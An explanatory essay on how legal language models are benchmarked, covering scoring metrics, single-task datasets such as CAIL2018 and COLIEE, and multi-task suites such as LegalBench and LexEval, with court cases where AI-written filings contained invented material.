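# Single-task and multi-task benchmarks for legal language models, and whether they measure reliability

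## How legal language models are tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Its developers build it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts words well across an enormous body of writing. A legal language model, in the broad sense, is any such model used for legal work. Some are built specifically for law. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counted sixteen families of these, most of them small and trained further on material such as statutes, judgments and exam questions. Many others are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, used by people with legal problems.

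Researchers test legal language models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark contains bar exam questions, another contains judgments to summarise, and another contains criminal cases for which the model must predict the sentence. The scores are easy to report and compare, but it is harder to determine how far a judge or client can rely on them. People are already using the models while that question remains open.

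### Judges, lawyers and the public

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, sort users into three groups. Judges use the models to sort incoming cases, draft documents and check decisions. Of the 112 US federal judges who replied to a survey described in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges with an interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. Judges in England and Wales have Microsoft's Copilot assistant on their own computer platform, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), which warns that AI is spreading through the justice system faster than independent evidence about its effects.

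In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a restraining order against a state law that limits the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in schools. The order contained invented statutory text and named people who were not parties to the case (The Washington Times, 2025). A law clerk had used Perplexity, a general AI tool, to pull together information from the case file, and an early draft went out without the usual review. Wingate and Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey with a similar problem, withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Wingate now wants a printed copy of every cited case attached to the final draft, and Neals has forbidden clerks to draft opinions with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses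 Owning Up to AI Use*.

Lawyers use language models for research, contract review, drafting, case summaries and the analysis of evidence. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, was handling the appeal of a man serving life for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case papers, expecting what he later called "a bulletproof summary". The resulting brief contained invented police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's supreme court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). A public defender is now handling the appeal.

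Nobody knows how common AI-invented material is in court filings. The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris who lists court decisions about it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025, and Vaquill AI, a vendor with an interest in the subject, found 2,184 cases on the list in October 2026. The list includes only errors that somebody caught, and there is no matching count of filings in which AI helped and nothing went wrong.

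Members of the public ask the models to explain statutes, summarise judgments and guide them through procedures, and they are the least able to check the answers. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) recounts the case of Sadnan Khan, an Australian worker whom the supermarket chain Aldi dismissed three days before he reached the six months of employment that an unfair-dismissal claim requires. The tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, counts up to the day the worker receives notice, but Khan's AI-written filings relied on the day the dismissal took effect, even after the Commission had repeatedly explained the point. He gave up at the hearing, and the Commission ordered him to pay 1,230 Australian dollars of Aldi's costs. The same article mentions a university lecturer who used AI and beat his employer's lawyers before the same tribunal. Such cases will keep coming.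 Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026), a law firm's note on Khan's case, quotes a Commission official as saying that around 40 to 50 per cent of people reported using AI to make an application.

Anyone who checked the statute book or the trial transcript could have caught the first two errors. Khan's error was a real date in the wrong place in a real rule, and a reader has to know how the rule works to catch it. A test that detects invented citations might miss Khan's error.

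### Scoring a choice

A benchmark has three parts. The items are individual tasks, often with a document attached. Each item has a reference answer that counts as correct, such as the court's actual verdict, the official mark scheme or a lawyer's summary. The metric is the rule for scoring the model's answer against the reference answer.

Hu and colleagues divide the tasks into decision tasks and generation tasks. In a decision task the model chooses, ranks or predicts, for example by picking an option in an exam question, ordering past cases by relevance, or forecasting a sentence. In a generation task it writes something, such as a summary of a judgment or a piece of advice. Decision tasks are much easier to score, and researchers tend to favour them. Hou and colleagues found that classification, the sorting of items into set categories, was prominent in all the general benchmarks they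 compared. Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 140 papers in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* and found that nearly 96% of those on predicting judgments treated the task as classification, typically between two outcomes such as guilty and not guilty, although a real judgment also gives reasons.

The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right. Seven right answers out of ten make 70%.

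Accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that 10 of the 100 clauses in a contract are void. A model that flags nothing is right about 90 clauses and scores 90%, though it is useless. Researchers therefore use two further numbers. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that really are void, and recall is the share of void clauses that the model flagged. A model that flags eight clauses, six of them rightly, has a precision of 6/8, or 0.75, and a recall of 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

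F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The usual metric for rankings is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives credit for putting the best result first. An expert grades each past case for relevance. The metric divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of one more than the case's position in the list, so cases lower down count for less. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking, so a perfect list scores 1. Suppose three cases have grades 2, 1 and 0. If a model lists them in the order 0, 2, 1, its total is 0 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 ≈ 1.76. The total for the perfect order is 2 + 1/1.58 ≈ 2.63, so the NDCG is 1.76/2.63, or about 0.67.

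These numbers are less certain than they look because a language model answers in sentences even when the task is a choice, so someone has to write a rule that extracts the choice. Kelsall and colleagues cite a legal question-answering study by Hamdani and colleagues in which precision was 35% when the extracted text had to match the reference exactly. It rose to 73% when the researchers accepted alternative names for the same thing, and to 81.2% when they accepted near matches.

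### Scoring a text

A traditional shortcut for scoring written answers is to count the words they share with a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the model's answer gives precision. Researchers commonly report their F1 score.

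ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest series of words it shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, so it can rate a wrong answer above a correct one. For the reference "The tenant may end the lease before June", the answer "The tenant may not end the lease before June" has the opposite meaning but contains all eight reference words in order. Its recall is 8/8, its precision is 8/9 and its F1 is about 0.94. The correct answer "Until June the lessee is free to terminate" shares a series of only one word with the reference and scores about 0.13.

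Hu and colleagues point out that small differences in wording can change the legal meaning and its consequences. Kelsall and colleagues describe the opposite problem in work by Ammar and colleagues on 10,813 commercial cases in Arabic. Word-overlap metrics penalised predicted rulings that matched the real ones in substance, while human readers scored the same predictions favourably. Aarons's brief suggests a further weakness, which is that adding an invented witness to an otherwise faithful summary leaves its ROUGE-L recall unchanged and lowers its precision only slightly.

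Some researchers have tried to improve on scoring by word overlap. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so "tenant" and "lessee" count as similar. Liu and colleagues built a "legal text score" that gives more weight to key legal terms and lets the other words vary. Neither method guarantees that the score will reflect how much a single "not" can change the meaning of a lease.

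The alternative is to mark the answer against a rubric, as an examiner would. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by lawyers. For Khan's question, it might require the answer to state the six-month minimum, say that the period ends on the day of notice, conclude that he cannot claim, and warn him about costs. An answer that meets three of these four criteria scores 75%. Unless the lawyers gave the criteria different weights, an answer that leaves out the warning about costs scores the same as one that leaves out the end date, which decides whether he can claim.

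Results on a whole benchmark come in two forms. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the answers satisfy, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer satisfies every criterion. If a model meets all four criteria on one task and three of four on another, its criterion pass rate is 87.5% and its all-pass rate is 50%. The gap between the rates widens as rubrics get longer, so readers need to know which one a developer is quoting.

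Marking by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. For the rubric above, the judge would receive Khan's question, the answer and the four criteria, and return a yes or a no for each criterion. In the 2024 Challenge of AI in Law, a Chinese competition, models scored legal consultations for coherence, relevance, accurate legal knowledge and correct references to legal provisions. Hu and colleagues argue that a model that struggles with legal reasoning may be a poor judge of another model's reasoning, but they give no error rate. Their objection is strongest when the judge has to work out the law alone. With a good rubric, the judge only has to recognise whether a stated point appears in the answer, which is easier.

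Human experts are also an imperfect standard. In a study by Ma and colleagues, cited by Kelsall and colleagues, experienced lawyers looked for conflicts between contract clauses. They marked 43 conflicts but agreed on very few, which is a problem for any metric that treats one lawyer's answer as correct.

Of the 140 papers Kelsall and colleagues reviewed, about 41% used F1, 32% recall, 31% accuracy, 30% precision and 8.5% ROUGE. Some form of qualitative evaluation, mostly by the papers' own authors or by legal professionals, appeared in 36%. The review's last search was in February 2025, so these figures miss most of the recent growth in rubric-based tests.

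### The proposal for three dimensions

The proposal that recurs throughout the current debate comes from a January 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues, who reviewed existing benchmarks and ran no new tests of models. They start from the premise that a legal answer can go wrong in three places, and they assign one dimension of assessment to each.

The first dimension is output accuracy, which concerns the result and whether the final answer is correct. The second is legal reasoning, which concerns the process and whether the steps from rule and facts to conclusion are legally sound. A model might correctly tell Khan that he had no claim but give the wrong reason, that supermarkets are exempt from the Act. The third is trustworthiness, which concerns the constraints on the system and whether the model respects limits such as fairness, robustness, safety and privacy. If the advice to Khan changed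 when he gave a woman's name, the model would fail on this dimension, however good its original answer. Hu and colleagues hold that a model can look right on the first two dimensions and still be unfit for use because of the third.

Hu and colleagues criticize existing tests because researchers mostly evaluate one task at a time and seldom look at several dimensions together. Their survey's inventory supports at least the first point. It lists more than forty datasets for particular kinds of task and about a dozen suites that cover many tasks. Its AI ethics category holds two datasets. Hu and colleagues want to keep the single-task tests as material for a broader assessment, based mainly on generation tasks and on rubrics that legal experts design.

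A model may score well on finding cases, writing summaries and answering exam questions. Do those scores together show that a judge, a lawyer or a worker in Khan's position can rely on it? If not, would assessing the model along the three dimensions give better evidence?

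## Tests of a single legal task

In a single-task benchmark, every item calls for the same kind of work, so one score describes one skill. Most of these benchmarks test finding relevant cases, summarising judgments, predicting outcomes or answering questions about the law. Several of the best-known datasets are older than ChatGPT and were designed for earlier, smaller models. Hou and colleagues note that researchers now often rewrite the items as questions for language models. Knowing how much a high score on one task shows helps in judging whether several scores together measure reliability.

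### Finding cases

LeCaRDv2, a Chinese dataset from 2023, has 800 criminal cases as queries and about 55,000 judgments to search. Legal experts graded how relevant the candidates were to each query by comparing the nature of the offence, the penalty and the procedure. Researchers score a system with ranking metrics such as NDCG.

In the main case-law task of COLIEE, an annual competition, the organisers remove the citations from a Canadian judgment and ask which earlier cases it cited. The judge's citations are the reference answer, so nobody has to grade the answers by hand. The usual metric is F1.

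A high score on either dataset supports only the conclusion that the system, given a complete judgment, can pick out of a fixed collection the cases that experts or judges thought relevant. A lawyer with a new client has only the client's story, which may share few words with the precedents that matter. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured word overlap between queries and their correct documents in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.27 in COLIEE, 0.07 for US bar exam questions and 0.09 for questions about state housing law. BM25, an old formula for keyword search, had a recall of 38% in its top ten results on COLIEE and 5% on the bar exam questions. Some of that drop occurred because the bar exam search covered about 150 times as many documents.

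A retrieval score also doesn't measure whether a model answers correctly once it has the right document. Zheng and colleagues could test this because each of their questions comes with both a correct document and a correct answer. Their housing set has 6,853 yes-or-no questions, adapted from a database of eviction law that legal researchers had compiled by hand. They tried ten search methods and passed the results to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The share of questions with a correct statute among the top ten results ranged from 34% to 69% across the methods, but the share of correct answers ranged only from 65.7% to 66.8%. The model answered 58.8% of questions correctly without a statute and 75.3% when given the correct one.

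This is partly because Llama answered from whichever of the ten results made it most confident, so it could pass over a correct statute that the search had found. When it read only the top result, replacing BM25 with the best of the newer search models raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.3%. The possible gain from better search is also limited. If having the right statute raises the model's accuracy by about 16 points, finding it for another 10% of the questions can add only about 1.6 points.

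Recall predicted correct answers better on the bar exam questions than on the housing questions. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between the ten methods' recall and their correct answers (1 means an identical order) is about 0.87 for the bar exam and about 0.36 for housing. Even on the bar exam, the best and worst methods were only four points apart in correct answers.

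Llama 3 8B is a weak model by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of the search results. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, tested seven more recent models on 81 German public-law exam cases, each of which requires a full written opinion. The share of needed statutes among the top ten results ranged from 3.5% with the worst search method to 9.6% with the best. No method raised any model's mark by more than 4.1 points out of 100 compared with providing no statutes. Giving the model nearly all the statutes cited in the official solution added two to six points. The instructions with and without statutes also differed in wording, so the smallest differences mean little. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one. A retrieval score can tell a buyer whether a tool will find documents, but it gives little evidence that the tool's answers will be right.

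### Summarising judgments

Multi-LexSum, released in 2022, contains 9,280 summaries of US civil rights lawsuits from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an online archive. The archive's legally trained writers summarised each lawsuit from complaints, orders and settlements that often total more than 200 pages. The summaries range from one sentence to several paragraphs. CLSum pairs judgments from Britain, Canada, Australia and Hong Kong with the courts' own published summaries. Researchers usually evaluate models on both datasets with ROUGE and BERTScore.

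A high average ROUGE score shows that the model's summaries cover much the same ground as the experts' summaries, in similar words. It helps in choosing between two versions of one system, but it is weak evidence about any single summary. Suppose a 100-word reference contains the sentence "The appeal court lifted the injunction in 2019." A model omits that sentence and copies the other 92 words exactly. Its ROUGE-L precision is 1, its recall is 0.92 and its F1 is about 0.96. A client who reads the summary would believe that the injunction is still in force. In long lawsuits, later orders often replace earlier ones, so a summary can easily go wrong in this way.

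The choice of reference also determines which reader a summary is judged for. A court's public summary leaves out technical points that a lawyer preparing an appeal would want, so a summary written for that lawyer would lose marks on CLSum even if it served them well. Kelsall and colleagues point out that a text can be accurate for a lawyer and still be poor for a layperson.

The first published scores on Multi-LexSum came from models that predate ChatGPT, and those models did poorly. These scores are of little use for judging current models, which write fluently in their own words and so lose points on metrics that measure word overlap. Kelsall and colleagues recommend combining automatic metrics with human assessment.

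### Predicting judgments

CAIL2018, the standard example of a judgment-prediction dataset, contains more than 2.6 million criminal judgments published by Chinese courts. The model reads the part of a judgment that describes the facts and predicts the statutory articles the court applied, the charge and the prison term. Researchers compare these predictions with the actual judgment, scoring articles and charges with accuracy and F1, and prison terms by how close the prediction is. The CAIL2018 paper reports that prison terms were the hardest to predict.

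A high score shows that a model can match a court's description of the facts to the charge the court chose. That skill could help a judge check a draft for consistency. Many papers, however, present the task as forecasting, which would help a defendant or lawyer decide what to do before trial, when the court's description of the facts is not yet available.

Medvedeva and McBride object in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023) that researchers mostly take the facts from the finished judgment, which a judge writes after deciding the case. That text does not exist yet when a forecast would be useful. Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers and judged that only about 7% really predicted court decisions.

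A judgment can reveal its outcome in several ways. Some phrases state it outright, such as "the claim succeeds", and a careful researcher deletes them. A phrase such as "the claimant failed to" is less obvious because it describes the evidence but also indicates the result. The judge's selection of facts is the hardest to remove. A judge who has decided that an employee deserved dismissal will describe the misconduct at length and may leave out the employee's good record. A model could learn that long accounts of misconduct go with lost claims, and would then be inferring the outcome from how the judge wrote the decision.

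The cleanest remedy is to use documents from before the decision. Medvedeva and other colleagues tried this in 2021 with the European Court of Human Rights, and their models did worse on the earlier documents than on text from judgments. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, note that early documents may lack information that later affected the decision, so missing information could also explain the drop. Such documents are also rarely available in bulk. Britain's employment tribunals, for example, publish their judgments but not the forms in which workers and employers set out their cases.

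Watson and colleagues tested how much it matters that some phrases give away a case's result. They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 UK employment tribunal judgments and trained models to predict from short summaries whether the worker won, lost or got some other result. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, given here out of 100. A model that always predicted a loss would score about 22. The best simple model, which counts three-word phrases, scored 62.27. The researchers then used a language model to flag the revealing phrases. It flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases, and they reran the test in three ways.

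| Phrases in training | Phrases in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged | Only the 200 flagged | 56.07 |
| All | All except the flagged | 60.85 |
| All except the flagged | All except the flagged | 61.62 |

The second row supports the objection, since 4% of the phrases were enough for most of the score. The last row is evidence against it, because a model that never saw those phrases did almost as well. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can use judgments as data if they check them for contamination.

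That conclusion is a little too strong, because the summaries came from an earlier project that had already instructed a language model to leave out the outcome. The experiment therefore measured only the leakage that survived a first cleaning. The list of flagged phrases is also rough. In a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with the language model on only 53%. One phrase counted as revealing was "unauthorised deduction from", the start of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages, which is known before any hearing. And deleting phrases doesn't change which facts the judge chose to include. The experiment shows that the obvious giveaways are dispensable, but not that the remaining text is free of hindsight.

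In the same study, DeepSeek v3.1, a large Chinese language model, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five, well behind the simple phrase counter. Two doctoral students specialising in employment law, who read the same short summaries, scored about 51. Perhaps the summaries contain too little to reason from, and the phrase counter did better by learning how tribunals write.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can predict a court's decision from the evidence instead of the court's findings. For 657 Chinese civil cases, models were given the claimant's demands and a list of both sides' evidence, and had to say whether the court granted each demand in full, in part or not at all. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 50.7% of the demands. It was right on 51.5% when it first predicted the court's findings and then the result, and on 55.8%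 when it was given the court's actual findings. Always answering "in full", the most common result, would have been right on about 39%.

This test is closer to a lawyer's position before trial, but the researchers still extracted the evidence lists from finished judgments, so the court's wording may have influenced them. Leakage also doesn't account for the whole five-point difference, because a court decides which witnesses to believe, and a forecaster has to do that without the court's help.

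A further problem with language models is that they may have read about the case. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model's prediction about a 2018 appeal before a US federal court. The model gave a probability of zero to a result that did not happen, and all five claims in its reasoning described the court's actual decision. When a stricter method blocked all court records from after the cut-off date, the estimate rose to 0.15, which was less accurate but better reflected what could be known at that date. Legal cases showed the least contamination of this kind among the areas tested, since precedent and procedural history were usually enough for a prediction.

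A forecasting model also has to work on cases decided after its training data. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) divides 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions into three periods, so that researchers can train a model on one and test it on another. Performance fell across periods, and extra training on Swiss judgments did not prevent this. Researchers would have missed the drop if they had split the decisions into training and test sets at random.

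None of these repairs changes the form of the task, which Kelsall and colleagues criticize in a review in *AI & Society*. Nearly all the judgment-prediction studies they reviewed asked for a choice between labels, and only six of the 24 included any reasoning task. Checks on whether a document complies with a rule usually asked for a yes or a no. Only a few researchers offered "unclear" as an answer, so in most of these tests the model has to give a verdict even where the law is unclear. The model also doesn't have to explain its answer. In a study of hate speech rules by Luo and colleagues, models classified posts well, but they performed worse and made more things up when they also had to explain why.

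Kelsall and colleagues suspect that researchers turn legal work into classification tasks partly because they want to report accuracy and F1, which suit a choice between labels. This is plausible, although a count of published papers cannot show why researchers chose their tasks. Cost is an equally good explanation, since verdicts are already in the public record, while a lawyer would have to be paid to write a reference explanation.

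### Exam and statute questions

JEC-QA contains 26,365 questions from China's national judicial examination and its preparation materials. Some questions have more than one correct option. The metric is accuracy against the official answers. When the dataset appeared in 2020, the best system answered about 28% correctly, compared with 81% for people with legal training.

SARA tests whether a model can apply a written rule. It contains nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 short, hand-written cases. For most of the cases, the model must decide whether a particular provision applies to the person described, and for 100 it must calculate how much tax that person owes. The model is given the statute, so it does not need to know or find it.

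A high score on JEC-QA shows that a model knows the law in the syllabus and can choose among options when the question contains every fact that matters. A high score on SARA shows that it can apply a given text to given facts. Neither score shows whether the model would notice a missing fact. An exam question about Sadnan Khan's dismissal would include both the day he received notice and the day his employment ended. A worker asking at home might give only the second, and a good adviser would ask for the first. Users' questions can also be much shorter and vaguer than exam questions. Kelsall and colleagues cite a study in which people unfamiliar with such tools typed phrases like "Tenant rights" and "Evicted by landlord" into Google's Bard chatbot and got poor responses.

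Old exam questions are also a weak test because a model may have trained on them. Hou and colleagues list JEC-QA among the training sources of two Chinese legal models, Lawyer LLaMA and DISC-LawLLM, and DISC-LawLLM also used CAIL2018. The developers may have excluded the test questions, but a reader cannot tell from the score. Some newer test makers therefore keep material private. Zheng and colleagues held back a set of commercial practice questions for the bar exam, and Zubaer and colleagues do not publish their German cases. Zubaer and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the official solutions and found no sign that any model had memorised them.

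The 2020 result on JEC-QA is now mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues' figures are also becoming dated. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 50% of their four-option bar exam questions correctly without help. On the German cases, which require a complete opinion marked out of 100, the same model scored 19.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, and the third-placed model was more than 20 points behind both. Statute questions are still useful for finding out what weaker models lack, but the leading models now need harder tests.

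### The case for testing one task at a time

Single-task tests are worth keeping despite these weaknesses, because a fixed answer key gives the same mark to the same answer every time. Open-ended work has no such key. When Zubaer and colleagues had three model judges mark the opinions written by Claude Opus 5, one judge's average was 70 and another's was 90, although all three had the same official solutions. With judges this far apart, a developer cannot tell whether a change to a model improved it by two points.

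Single-task tests are also cheap to run, though building them can take months. Zheng and colleagues needed about six months to attach a supporting passage to each of their bar exam questions, but anyone can now run the public part of the test automatically. Kelsall and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that benchmarks can serve as a first filter to remove models without basic competence. For example, a benchmark can show, without the expense of a panel of lawyers, that a model cannot answer straightforward questions about housing law and so should not advise tenants.

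The strongest argument for testing a single legal task is that a narrow test can locate a fault exactly. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on 51,956 civil judgments from around 2021, when China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes. Each model had to determine which version of the law applied. Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the events happened, even if the legislature has since replaced it. Accuracy was above 70% where the new law applied and below 25% where the old law did. In a general legal exam with nine new-law questions for every old-law one, rates of 70% and 25% would average to about 65%, and that score would not show that the models did much worse on the old law.

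Because the task was so narrow, the researchers could also rule out some explanations for the models' errors. The models knew the different versions of the statutes and the rules for choosing between them, and better general reasoning did not consistently help. Hints about the timing of the law helped a great deal, which suggests that the models defaulted to the newer law despite knowing the older one. A developer can act on that finding, whereas a low mark on a complete legal opinion would not show whether the model had misread the facts, missed the statute, picked the wrong version or argued badly.

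Larger tests depend on scoring each task separately. Zubaer and colleagues could show that better search was not enough only because they scored the search and the opinions separately and then tested a third condition in which they supplied the correct statutes. This supports Hu and colleagues' plan to build broader tests from existing ones.

A simple test can predict performance on a complex one. Zubaer and colleagues asked 32 models to recite 100 statutory provisions from memory, given only the name and number of each. The models' rankings on this task and on the written opinions had a correlation of 0.92, or 0.75 after the researchers controlled for general ability. Reciting statutes is not part of a lawyer's job, and supplying their text did little to improve the opinions, so recitation is probably a sign of how thoroughly a model has learned German law. The 32 models also ranged from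 very small ones to some of the strongest available, and a correlation is easier to obtain across such a wide range. The test is less useful for comparing closely matched models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 74.5 and 74.9 out of 100 on recitation, but their opinions scored nine points apart.

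## Test suites that cover many legal tasks

A narrow test can locate a fault, but lawyers and judges use the same model for many kinds of work. Researchers have therefore combined narrow tests into larger collections called multi-task benchmarks. Hu and colleagues present these as the step beyond testing one task at a time. Whether they are depends on what "multi-task" means, and researchers use it in three senses.

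### Three meanings of "multi-task"

A multi-task benchmark can be just a collection of datasets about law. LexGLUE, from 2021, combines seven existing English-language datasets totaling about 235,000 items. Some test text classification and others test question answering. The datasets share little beyond their subject, their language and their scoring method, the F1 score.

Other benchmarks are built from a theory of what legal ability consists of, with tasks found or written for each part. LegalBench, an American benchmark, has 162 tasks sorted into six types of legal reasoning. The Chinese benchmark LawBench has 20 tasks on three levels. *LRAS* (2026), a paper on legal models that search for sources, describes these levels as memorising, understanding and applying legal knowledge. LexEval and LexGenius, also Chinese, use longer lists of abilities.

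In a chain, each step uses the model's answer to the previous one. To advise Sadnan Khan, a model would have to notice that the length of his employment matters, find the six-month rule, count to the right date and then tell him what to do. If it got the date wrong, its advice would be wrong too, however well written. LexGLUE, LegalBench and the three Chinese benchmarks are suites rather than chains, because no item depends on the answer to another.

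### How LegalBench works

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) wanted lawyers to help build *LegalBench*, so they published a call for tasks in August 2022. Practising lawyers, legal scholars and computer scientists contributed. The tasks come from 36 sources. Some were public datasets, some were unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research, and some were new. The team often reworked the older material heavily. For example, they turned CUAD, a dataset of contracts in which annotators had marked the important passages, into 38 yes-or-no tasks on single clauses. In one task, the model must decide whether a clause lets one party audit the other's books.

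Four of the six types of reasoning come from a formula that American lawyers call IRAC: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. The other two are interpretation, which means reading a contract or statute correctly, and rhetorical understanding, which means recognising a passage's role in an argument, such as defining a term.

In one item, the model must decide which law governs Alice's contract to sell Bob her bike for $50, given the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods and the common law governs contracts for land and services. Answering that the Code governs is enough to earn the mark for the conclusion. To earn the marks for application, the model must also explain its answer. A marker checks whether the explanation contains an error, such as a misstated rule or bad arithmetic, and whether it contains any analysis.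 An explanation that the Code applies because it covers goods has no error, but it lacks analysis because it leaves out the step that a bike is a good.

Twelve tasks are scored both ways. The team tested three commercial models from 2023 this way, and their averages show why the second score matters.

| Model | Right conclusion (%) | Explanation without errors (%) | Explanation with analysis (%) |
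|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 score similarly on conclusions alone, but GPT-3.5 gave a real analysis much less often. The columns are not exactly comparable because the grader read only 30 explanations per task for six of the tasks.

For most of the other tasks, a computer checks whether the model gave the right label. Where one label is much more common than another, the team used balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on each label. If 10 of a contract's 100 clauses are void, a model that flags none of them scores 50% on balanced accuracy but 90% on ordinary accuracy.

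In LegalBench, Guha and colleagues had a person with legal training mark explanations against a written guide for each task. Hu and colleagues mention this marking in their description of the benchmark, but they object that its metrics are too light for complex reasoning, especially in written answers, and that surface similarity to a reference text cannot capture whether an argument is sound. Their objection does not apply to the explanations, because Guha and colleagues did not mark them by similarity.

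A better objection is that little of LegalBench tests reasoning. Hu and colleagues chose it as their example of a legal reasoning test, but only 12 of its 162 tasks ask the model to explain how a rule applies. Nearly all the others score only the answer, so in Hu and colleagues' terms they measure output accuracy. The expert marking of explanations is also hard to repeat, because someone has to read every explanation from each new model.

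Hu and colleagues also object that IRAC suits common-law countries such as the United States better than civil-law countries such as China. Guha and colleagues think that their framework extends easily to other countries' law, but their tasks lean heavily towards American law, so the benchmark gives little evidence of whether it does.

### How LexEval works

*LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) adapts Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to order learning goals, into six levels: memorisation, understanding, logical inference, discrimination (judging the value of legal information), generation and ethics. The benchmark has 14,150 questions in 23 tasks. Eleven tasks reuse existing datasets, including CAIL2018 and JEC-QA, and two use questions from China's national legal examination. For the other ten, 18 people who had passed that examination wrote new questions and were paid 70 US cents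 for each one approved.

The team turned everything except the four writing tasks into multiple-choice questions, because accuracy is a clear metric and easy to compute. The model therefore predicts a defendant's sentence by picking one of five bands, and finds a similar case by picking from four candidates, where the wrong ones are irrelevant cases drawn at random. A lawyer looking for a similar case would search through thousands of judgments, many of them nearly relevant.

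In one question, a hotel guest tries to leave for the train station without paying. An attendant holds him back and calls the police, and the guest threatens to sue because he has missed his train. The model must decide whether the hotel violated his personal freedom, violated his right to make a claim, exercised a right of defence, or engaged in self-help. The correct answer is self-help, which allows people to protect their own claims in an emergency. Li and colleagues class this as a multi-step reasoning task, but their standard instruction tells models to answer without an explanation, so the score covers only the last step.

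Hu and colleagues criticise LexEval for relying on exam-style questions. Real cases contain ambiguous, irrelevant and misleading information, while the hotel question contains little beyond the relevant facts. They also point out that the privacy task measures knowledge of privacy law. One of its questions asks which of four acts violates somebody's privacy: exposing a thief in the act, reporting corruption, disclosing patients' conditions without permission, or telling a teacher that a classmate is cheating. A model that answers correctly might still copy a client's medical history into a letter to the other side, and no question in the task tests for this.

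Both criticisms are fair, and they come partly from people who worked on LexEval, since Haitao Li, Qingyao Ai and Yiqun Liu helped to write both LexEval and the survey. The survey's criticism of similarity metrics also applies to LexEval, which scores its writing tasks with ROUGE-L alone. Li and colleagues accept that this metric may not accurately represent a model's legal performance.

### What a suite adds and what its average hides

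A suite's main advantage is breadth. A model that has learned to name criminal charges and little else can top a single-task benchmark, but its weakness shows when it has to interpret a contract or draft an analysis. A suite also shows where a model is strong and weak, which was the purpose of both benchmarks. Li and colleagues wanted to show developers which abilities to improve, and Guha and colleagues concluded from their results that people should judge models for legal use task by task.

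Readers usually see a model's average score rather than its score on each task. GPT-4 and Qwen-14B-Chat, a smaller Chinese model, came first and second on LexEval in 2024, with averages less than four points apart. Their scores on individual tasks differed much more.

| LexEval task | GPT-4 (%) | Qwen-14B-Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the entities in a text | 96.2 | 91.8 |
| Predicting the statutory article | 68.3 | 91.0 |
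| Recognising bias and discrimination | 65.2 | 29.2 |
| Predicting the penalty | 53.7 | 27.9 |
| Knowing how the law has changed | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Average of all 23 tasks | 52.4 | 48.6 |

The average would not help a prosecutor's office that wants a tool for finding the right article, because the second-placed model was 23 points better at that task. It also would not show that both models did very poorly on questions about how the law had changed over time. These models are now old, but averaging would hide the same kind of information about new ones.

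Averages within one ability can mislead in the same way. GPT-4 averaged about 75% across LegalBench's interpretation tasks. Within that group, it scored at least 88% on average when classifying short contract clauses but 48% when answering multiple-choice questions about merger agreements.

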